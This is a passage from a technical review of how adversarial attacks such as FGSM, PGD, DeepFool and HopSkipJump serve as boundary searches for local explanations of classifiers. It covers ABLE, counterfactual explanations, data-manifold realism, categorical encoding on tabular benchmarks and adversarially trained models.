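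Another problem, raised by Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) in *AttEXplore*, is that AGI targets a chosen class and may cross the boundaries of several others on the way, so its total can include gradients that have little to do with the decision. Their method, also called AttEXplore, uses transferable attacks, which are designed to produce examples that fool several models.

At each step, AttEXplore makes several altered versions of the picture. For each version, it adds noise, converts the picture into a sum of wave patterns, changes the strength of each pattern at random, and converts the result back into a picture. It then averages the gradients over these versions, shifts each pixel of the picture according to the sign of the averaged gradient, and adds the product of that shift and the averaged gradient to the explanation.

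Zhu and colleagues report that this outperforms other attribution methods. They argue that a model's exact boundary is unreliable because training data are usually far from it. They also argue that changing the input is to some extent equivalent to changing the model's parameters. Their example is a linear model, where setting a feature to zero has the same effect as setting its weight to zero. In a deep network, the equivalence holds only for the weights that multiply the input directly.

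The goal also differs from ABLE's. An explanation of one target model should include its peculiarities, such as the newsgroup classifier's reliance on the word "Posting". An attack designed to exploit weaknesses shared by many models may leave these peculiarities out of the explanation. Because AttEXplore combines noise with an attack at every step, its scores do not show which of the two helps.

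### An earlier test of different samples

Knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to imitate a larger "teacher", offers the closest thing to a controlled comparison of samples. Heo, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Knowledge Distillation with Adversarial Samples Supporting Decision Boundary*, added samples near the teacher's boundary to the student's training. The student's role is similar to a surrogate's, although the student has to imitate the teacher everywhere.

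The attack resembles DeepFool. It chooses a target class and moves the sample against the gradient of the original class's score minus the target's. The steps get smaller near the boundary, but a small constant keeps the sample from stalling before it crosses. The attack ends as soon as the sample crosses, and the method discards samples that enter a third class or take too long.

One experiment used the same networks throughout and changed only the type of extra sample. The table shows the student's accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over ten training runs.

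| Extra samples | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 86.66% |
| Random noise | 86.73% |
| DeepFool | 86.95% |
| FGSM | 87.06% |
| Heo and colleagues' attack | 87.32% |

All the attacks helped more than random noise, which is some evidence that attack samples carry more information about a classifier. The differences are small. FGSM's lead over DeepFool corresponds to 11 of the 10,000 test pictures, and Heo and colleagues do not report the spread between runs. DeepFool's samples were the closest to the boundary, but FGSM did at least as well, so the closest samples were not clearly the most useful.

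The results apply only partly to local explanations. The student learned from the teacher's probabilities and was scored on its accuracy on the true labels, rather than its agreement with the teacher near one input. The random noise was not directed at the boundary, so the table cannot show whether an attack is better than another method of reaching the boundary.

Another of their measures would suit surrogates well. They attack the teacher and the student from the same picture and compute the cosine between the two perturbations. A linear surrogate's smallest perturbation lies along its boundary normal, so this measure would compare the surrogate's direction with the target model's, regardless of the surrogate's steepness.

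### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compares an attack with a non-attack boundary search while keeping everything else fixed. Khadka and colleagues vary the attack in ABLE, but they do not compare ABLE with Local Surrogate or DBA, which also fit a linear model at the boundary.

A suitable experiment could use ABLE's starting points and change only the search:

1. From each starting point, look for a boundary crossing with DeepFool, HopSkipJump, growing spheres, or bisection towards training records of another class. Give each search the same amount of computation.
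2. Bisect all the crossings to the same pair width.
3. Fit the same logistic regression, with the same penalty, to each set of pairs.
4. Measure the angle between each surrogate and the true normal, using a target model whose boundaries are known, such as the flower rule.
5. Repeat the test on trained networks and score every surrogate on the same points near the boundary.

The experiments should also include a regression on the model's probabilities around the input, with a tuned noise width. This would show whether the boundary search is worth the extra computation when the model returns probabilities.

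The geometry suggests that the choice of search should hardly matter on a flat boundary once the pairs are narrow. Random search might even do better there, because it scatters the crossings more widely, which determines the surrogate's direction more firmly. On a curved boundary, that scatter should be a disadvantage that grows with the number of features. An attack should therefore help most with models that have many features and strongly curved boundaries. For a credit model with six features, growing spheres might work just as well as an attack.

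## Whether the sampled points are meaningful inputs

A search for the boundary can end at an input that could never occur, such as a loan applicant with 1.4 children. Realistic inputs lie in a region of input space called the data manifold. Critics object that attacks search for a model's weaknesses, many of which lie off the manifold, where the model had no training data. A surrogate fitted there may describe a part of the boundary far from any real applicant.

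### Why attacks leave the data manifold

Suppose two standardised features have the same value in every real record because they measure the same thing. All real records then lie on a diagonal line. A linear model with weights (3, −2) gives them the same scores as one with weights (0.5, 0.5), since both pairs of weights add up to 1. The two models are therefore equally accurate on real records.

Both models give a record at (1, 1) a score of 1. With weights (0.5, 0.5), the nearest boundary point is (0, 0), a possible record 1.41 away. With weights (3, −2), the nearest boundary point is (0.77, 1.15), only 0.28 away, where the two features have inconsistent values. An attack on the second model finds this point, and the boundary normal there gives the second feature a negative weight. In real records, however, the second feature rises only when the first does, and the score then rises too.

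Researchers disagree about how typical this is. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) reviews several accounts of why adversarial examples exist. Some researchers hold that they lie in regions of very low probability, or slightly outside the data, near a tilted boundary like the one above. Others attribute them to the models' linearity. Still others argue that the models rely on features that predict the class but that people don't use. If so, the changes an attack makes carry information, even if they look like noise.

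The usual reply to the objection is that an explanation should describe the model as it is. If the model has weights (3, −2), a typing error in the second column can reverse a decision, and whoever maintains the model should know that. In one of Freiesleben's examples, an applicant gets a loan by adding two pets to the form, and an explanation that gives weight to pets would be very useful to the bank.

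Random noise also moves points off the manifold. It changes the two features independently, so almost every noisy copy is off the diagonal, and a regression on those copies gives the same ratio of 3 to −2. In spaces with many features, a noisy copy that crosses the boundary is usually much further from the input than an adversarial example.

Some methods use training data to keep the sample realistic. Khadka and colleagues mention one LIME variant that perturbs the input in the latent space of an autoencoder (a network that compresses data and reconstructs it) and another that selects existing records by clustering. Vlassopoulos and colleagues search towards real examples for the same purpose. Khadka and colleagues consider it an advantage that ABLE needs no training data, but without any data a method has no information about which combinations of values are realistic.

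The objection matters most to someone who wants to know how the decision would change for realistic applicants. For that reader, a simple correction is to project the boundary normal onto the directions in which the training data vary. In the example, this turns (3, −2) into (0.5, 0.5). The original normal is better for finding errors or manipulation. A developer can also build a model that behaves differently on unrealistic inputs, and an explanation fitted to those inputs would then misdescribe its behavior on real ones.

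### Measurements on images

Nobody has an exact description of the manifold of photographs, so *Less is More* (Garcia, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used two proxy measures. FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) compares two sets of images by the features that an image-recognition network extracts from them. LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) compares an altered image with its original, and its scores correlate with human perception. Lower values on either measure mean greater similarity.

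They attacked 500 CIFAR-10 images with HopSkipJump, allowing each pixel value to change by at most 3.1% of its range. In some variants, the attack searched for a direction on a coarse grid and then enlarged the result to full size.

| Target model | Search grid | FID | LPIPS | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | full image | 0.240 | 0.496 | 100% |
| Standard | 16 × 16 | 0.085 | 0.543 | 98% |
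| Standard | 4 × 4 | 0.012 | 0.651 | 47% |
| Adversarially trained | full image | 0.244 | 0.676 | 27% |
| Adversarially trained | 16 × 16 | 0.074 | 0.654 | 30% |
| Adversarially trained | 4 × 4 | 0.026 | 0.709 | 13% |

Garcia and colleagues conclude that a coarse search stays closer to the manifold. FID supports this, falling to a twentieth of its value on the standard model, but LPIPS rises from 0.496 to 0.651. They consider the rise unimportant because it is within one standard deviation. However, the standard deviation measures the spread between images, and the uncertainty of an average over hundreds of images is much smaller.

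The two measures can disagree because neither measures distance to the data manifold. LPIPS measures how different an image looks from its original, and an image can look very different and still resemble a photograph. For tabular data, the distance from each attack point to the nearest training record would be a simple substitute for distance to the manifold. Khadka and colleagues report no such measurement for ABLE's pairs.

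### Adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations

Like an adversarial example, a counterfactual explanation is a nearby input with a different prediction, but people generally regard it as meaningful. In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) call the two formally equivalent, yet only the counterfactual seems to explain anything. They attribute this difference to semantics, arguing that a counterfactual explains when the reader can understand what has changed. "Your salary would have to be 5,000 euros higher" meets this condition, while a list of 3,000 tiny pixel changes doesn't.

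Freiesleben accepts that the same optimisation problem can produce both adversarial examples and counterfactuals, but argues that they differ in two properties. An adversarial example has to be misclassified, meaning that the model's prediction is wrong by some outside standard, whereas a counterfactual only has to change the prediction, and the new prediction may well be right. A counterfactual should also be as close to the input as possible, but an adversarial example may be further away as long as the model misclassifies it.

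By this definition, ABLE's attack points are not necessarily adversarial examples. If an attack lowers a refused applicant's debt so that the model approves them, and such an applicant would repay, the model's approval is correct. Whether the point is adversarial depends on its true label, which neither the attack nor the surrogate uses.

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared the algorithms mathematically. A standard counterfactual method looks for the point x′ that minimises

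(f(x′) − s)² + λ · ‖x′ − x‖²

where s is the target score, 0 at the boundary, and λ sets how strongly the method prefers points near the input. For a locally linear score with weights w, the solution is a step along the boundary normal:

step = (s − f(x)) · w / (λ + ‖w‖²)

With s = 0, this is DeepFool's step except for the λ in the denominator. In the three-feature example from earlier sections, the score is 1.95 and ‖w‖² is 10.01. Before its overshoot is applied, DeepFool moves the point 0.616, exactly to the boundary. With λ = 1, the counterfactual method moves it 0.560 in the same direction, just short of the boundary.

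Pawelczyk and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the distance between the two results. In this example, the bound on the Euclidean distance is 5.55, while the actual distance is 0.056. The bound is so loose because it allows for differences in every direction, although both steps here lie along the normal.

They also state that the two methods coincide when λ = ‖w‖²/(‖w‖² − 1). But under their formula for the step, this value leaves the counterfactual 10% short of the boundary in the example, and the methods match exactly only as λ approaches zero. This error does not affect their main conclusion, because the direction is the same for every λ.

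Pawelczyk and colleagues also analyze methods that try to stay on the data manifold. C-CHVAE, a counterfactual method, and the natural adversarial example attack both search the latent space of a generative model for the smallest change that alters the prediction. If they use the same generative model and can change every feature, they solve the same problem. In experiments on real and synthetic data, these two methods gave more similar results than the other pairs compared.

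Calling a point a counterfactual does not make it realistic. When a counterfactual search and an adversarial attack return the same point, the counterfactual needs the same additional constraints as the adversarial pair to be plausible.

### One row of the Adult data

The problem is easy to see in tables because many of their columns can hold only certain values. Khadka and colleagues converted categories to whole numbers, for example by label encoding, which gives each category its own integer. They then standardised these codes like any other column, and the attacks treat them as continuous.

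The first record in Adult Income describes a 39-year-old white man who has never married, holds a bachelor's degree and works 40 hours a week for a state government. The table shows how an FGSM step with the library's default budget of 0.3 changes seven of his 14 features. The values are based on approximate standard deviations from the dataset and the assumption that the encoder numbers the categories alphabetically from 0.

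| Feature | Original value | After a step up | After a step down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 39 | 43.1 | 34.9 |
| Hours per week | 40 | 43.7 | 36.3 |
| Education, as a level from 1 to 16 | 13 | 13.77 | 12.23 |
| Education, as a category | 9 (bachelor's) | 10.16 | 7.84 |
| Marital status | 4 (never married) | 4.45 | 3.55 |
| Race | 4 (White) | 4.25 | 3.75 |
| Sex | 1 (male) | 1.14 | 0.86 |

The new ages and working hours are plausible, but a marital status of 4.45 lies between the codes for "never married" and "separated", and a race of 4.25 is above the highest code. DeepFool takes smaller steps, but they are fractional too. ABLE's starting points are also fractional, because the noise moves every feature slightly before any attack begins.

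A neural network will compute an output for a person whose marital status is coded as 4.45, but its training data contained nobody like that. The position of the decision boundary between two codes depends on how the network happens to interpolate. TabTransformer normally looks up a stored vector for each category, and a fractional code has none, so Khadka and colleagues presumably passed the codes to it as ordinary numbers.

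Rounding repairs some of this damage but can undo the attack. It returns the man's marital status, race and sex to their original values, and the prediction may revert too. The dataset also records education in two columns. The attack raised both values, and after rounding, one column gives him a doctorate and the other the level of a master's degree.

The coefficients are also hard to interpret. Marital status is coded alphabetically, from "divorced" (0) to "widowed" (6), so a positive weight means that the score rises along that order. The surrogate may describe the target model's slope correctly, because the model received the same codes, but the man can't learn from the weight what difference marriage would make.

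A person can't become younger or change his race. An explanation meant as advice shouldn't suggest changing such attributes, but an auditor checking for discrimination needs to know how much they affect the decision. A program can hold them fixed during the attacks and still let the starting noise vary them. On a flat boundary, a surrogate fitted to narrow pairs should then recover their weights. If the noise doesn't vary them either, they are constant throughout the sample, and the surrogate can't estimate their weights.

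### Miscounted features in the benchmark

Khadka and colleagues list Credit Default as having 23 categorical features and no continuous ones. In the UCI repository, 14 of the 23 features are quantities: the credit limit, the client's age, six monthly bills and six monthly payments. Another six are codes for late repayment, and only sex, education and marital status are plain categories. They also list Covertype as having 10 categorical and 44 continuous features, but those counts are reversed. The dataset has ten measurements, such as elevation and slope, and 44 yes-or-no columns for wilderness areas and soil types.

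These may only be errors in a table. But Khadka and colleagues used a tool that detects feature types automatically, and it may have treated the whole-number amounts in Credit Default as categories. Label encoding would then have replaced each distinct amount with a code. Unless the codes follow the order of the amounts, a small change in the code could turn a small bill into a very large one.

CALIME works only on continuous features. By the correct counts, most features in Credit Default are continuous, so this restriction is not a good explanation for CALIME's low average R² of 0.38 on that dataset.

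On Covertype, standardisation puts "no" and "yes" far apart for rare soil types. If a soil type occurs on one plot in a thousand, its column has a standard deviation of 0.032, so changing the entry from "no" to "yes" moves it by 32 standard deviations. An FGSM step of 0.3 standard deviations covers about 1% of that distance. The surrogate's coefficient therefore describes how the model's output changes when the entry moves slightly from "no" towards "yes", which may have little to do with its output for a plot that has that soil.

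An attack may hardly be needed on the Car Evaluation dataset. Three of its features have four possible values and the other three have three. The dataset contains all 1,728 combinations, so any other point is not a possible car. To explain one car's rating, a program can change one feature at a time to each of its other values. This takes 15 queries, compared with several hundred for ABLE, and every point it produces is a possible car.

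If the sample is restricted to valid points, though, the two points in a pair cannot always be close together. Changing the man's sex in Adult Income, for example, moves that feature by 2.1 standard deviations, ten times ABLE's noise radius. When all the features are categorical, many different planes separate the valid points equally well, so there is no single boundary normal to recover. In that case, a list of the changes that reverse the decision is a better explanation than a set of weights.

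### Attacks that respect constraints

Security researchers have adapted several attacks to tabular data. *TabAttackBench* (2025), a benchmark of such attacks, describes LowProFool as a version of DeepFool that uses a weighted distance to decide which features to change. *CaFA* (2025) modifies PGD to account for the attacker's effort, feasibility and database constraints (rules that a valid record must satisfy).

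*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) introduces CAPGD, another variant of PGD, which projects the point back into the valid data space after every step. ABLE could use it for both attacks. But CAPGD, like PGD, is designed to raise the loss within a budget, so its points may end up well past the boundary.

Narrowing such a pair by bisection would bring back the fractional categories, because the midpoint between two codes is usually not a category. Kazoom and colleagues' label-only attack handles this by moving each categorical feature to the nearest permitted value. One could also start at one point of the pair and switch its features to the other point's values one at a time. The label has to change at some switch, and the points before and after that switch differ in a single feature. Both points are valid as long as the features don't constrain one another.

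Points sampled by adversarial attacks often break constraints that real inputs satisfy. In records of network traffic, for example, the number of bytes divided by the number of packets cannot exceed the largest packet size. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) tested five attacks on such data, including FGSM, PGD and HopSkipJump, and acknowledge that all five can produce records that no real connection could generate.

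*Optimized Instance Alteration for Explaining and Assessing Robustness of Classifiers* (Kuriabov, Miller and Li, 2026) proposed a penalty that favours changes to related features. It applies to each pair of features the search changes together, and is larger when the two are weakly correlated in the training data. On Breast Cancer, a search that minimised only the Euclidean length of the change altered an average of 28.2 of the 30 features, compared with 7.5 when the penalty was added. On COIL2000, a dataset of insurance customers, the penalty reduced the average from 80.7 of 85 features to 13.8.

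The shorter lists are easier to read, but the longer ones are not mistakes. If all 30 features influence a linear model's score, the shortest path across its boundary changes all 30, and a surrogate needs that information to recover the boundary's normal. Accounting for correlations between features does not guarantee valid inputs. In one COIL2000 example, the method raised a customer's predicted probability of buying a policy from 0.43 to 0.50 with three changes, mainly to a relationship-status feature. Kuriabov and colleagues treat every feature as numeric, so the new value may not correspond to a real customer.

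### PGD's step size on standardised tables

Rajhans and Khawarev also found that PGD can be weaker than FGSM on standardised tables, although PGD is meant to improve on FGSM. They attacked a small neural network that detects network intrusions, using ten PGD steps and budgets of up to 0.3 per feature. Their robustness index is the neural network's average accuracy over all the budgets, so a higher value means a weaker attack.

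| Attack | Step size | Furthest a feature can move at a budget of 0.3 | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
| PGD | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.761 |
| PGD | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.724 |
| FGSM | | 0.30 | 0.713 |
| PGD | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.679 |
| PGD | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.674 |

The third column, which is simple multiplication, explains the anomaly. Ten steps of 0.01 can move a feature by only 0.10, so PGD cannot use the rest of the budget. Once the steps are long enough to use all of it, PGD is the stronger attack. Rajhans and Khawarev instead attribute the anomaly to the clipping of steps at small budgets, and wrongly state that ten steps of 0.01 add up to 0.30. They also call the effect specific to standardised tables, but it would occur on any data if the steps were too short for the budget.

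ABLE does not have this problem with the library's default of up to 100 steps of 0.1. But a user who chose ten steps of 0.01 to land closer to the boundary would. Raising the budget above 0.10 would then have no effect, so ABLE's loop might never end. Rajhans and Khawarev recommend setting the step size to the budget divided by the number of steps. CAPGD avoids the problem by starting with steps of twice the budget and halving them when the loss stops rising.

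### Images and text

Khadka and colleagues tested ABLE only on tabular data and leave images and text to future work. For images, they suggest measuring perturbation size with LPIPS or with SSIM, which compares brightness, contrast and structure in small patches. This would keep the attack points visually similar to the original but not necessarily realistic, since an image with faint noise can also get a good score.

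A more basic difficulty is the number of features. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so ABLE would need at least that many pairs to determine a boundary normal, about 20 times as many as it uses for tables. Grouping pixels into super-pixels, as LIME does, would reduce the number of pairs needed.

Garcia and colleagues tried something similar to study attacks, fitting LIME's linear model to the points HopSkipJump had queried instead of to randomly perturbed copies of the image. Averaged over the stages of the attack, R² was 0.26 when the attack searched the full image and 0.76 when it searched a 4 × 4 grid. On a picture of a ship, the coefficients from the coarse grids outlined the ship more clearly. Part of the improvement is probably automatic, because the same few hundred queries have far fewer directions to cover on a coarse grid. Their algorithm also computes R² on the same points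 it used for the fit, which inflates the value.

Kuriabov and colleagues tried to make the changes easier to interpret by penalising changes to pixels far from object edges. On 50 photographs of flowers, their method changed fewer pixels than two earlier counterfactual methods, and the changed pixels were closer to edges. The method suits people who want to see what would correct a misclassification, but it biases a surrogate. Even if the classifier relies on the colour in the middle of a petal, the pairs would still differ mainly along the outline.

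Text cannot be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. A language model represents each word or part of a word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. A gradient attack can move an embedding slightly, but the result usually does not correspond to any word. Attacks that replace whole words avoid this problem. As with categorical tabular data, the points in each pair would be valid but far apart, and a replacement can change a sentence's meaning so much that a different prediction is correct. Khadka and colleagues do not propose a method for text.

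### Adversarially trained models

Adversarial training adds attacked examples with their correct labels to the training data. In the earlier example of two identical features, it would favour the weights (0.5, 0.5) if the attacks were limited in Euclidean length. Of all the weights that give real records the same scores, these put the boundary furthest from those records. The nearest boundary point would then be a possible record, and the boundary normal would weight both features equally.

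Such training also tends to make the boundary smoother, which helps a linear surrogate. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found that the gradient at the input lies closer to the boundary normal in robust networks. But this also means a regression around the input may do as well as an attack, so ABLE's advantage should shrink on these models.

The evidence that attack points become more realistic is weaker. In Garcia and colleagues' experiment, the successful examples from full-image HopSkipJump were no closer to real photographs on the adversarially trained network than on the standard one, as measured by FID and LPIPS. Their FID was almost the same, and their LPIPS was higher. The attack's success rate fell from 100% to 27%, so the boundary had moved away from most images. The cap on pixel changes may hide an improvement, because it excludes boundary points that are further away.

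Rajhans and Khawarev added FGSM examples to the training data of their neural networks for tabular data. The robustness index rose by about 0.08 to 0.12, while accuracy on unaltered data fell by 2–4%. They did not examine whether attacks on the retrained networks produced more plausible records. Even if they did, a bank could not use retraining to explain a decision it has already made, because the retrained network is a different model and might have produced a different decision.
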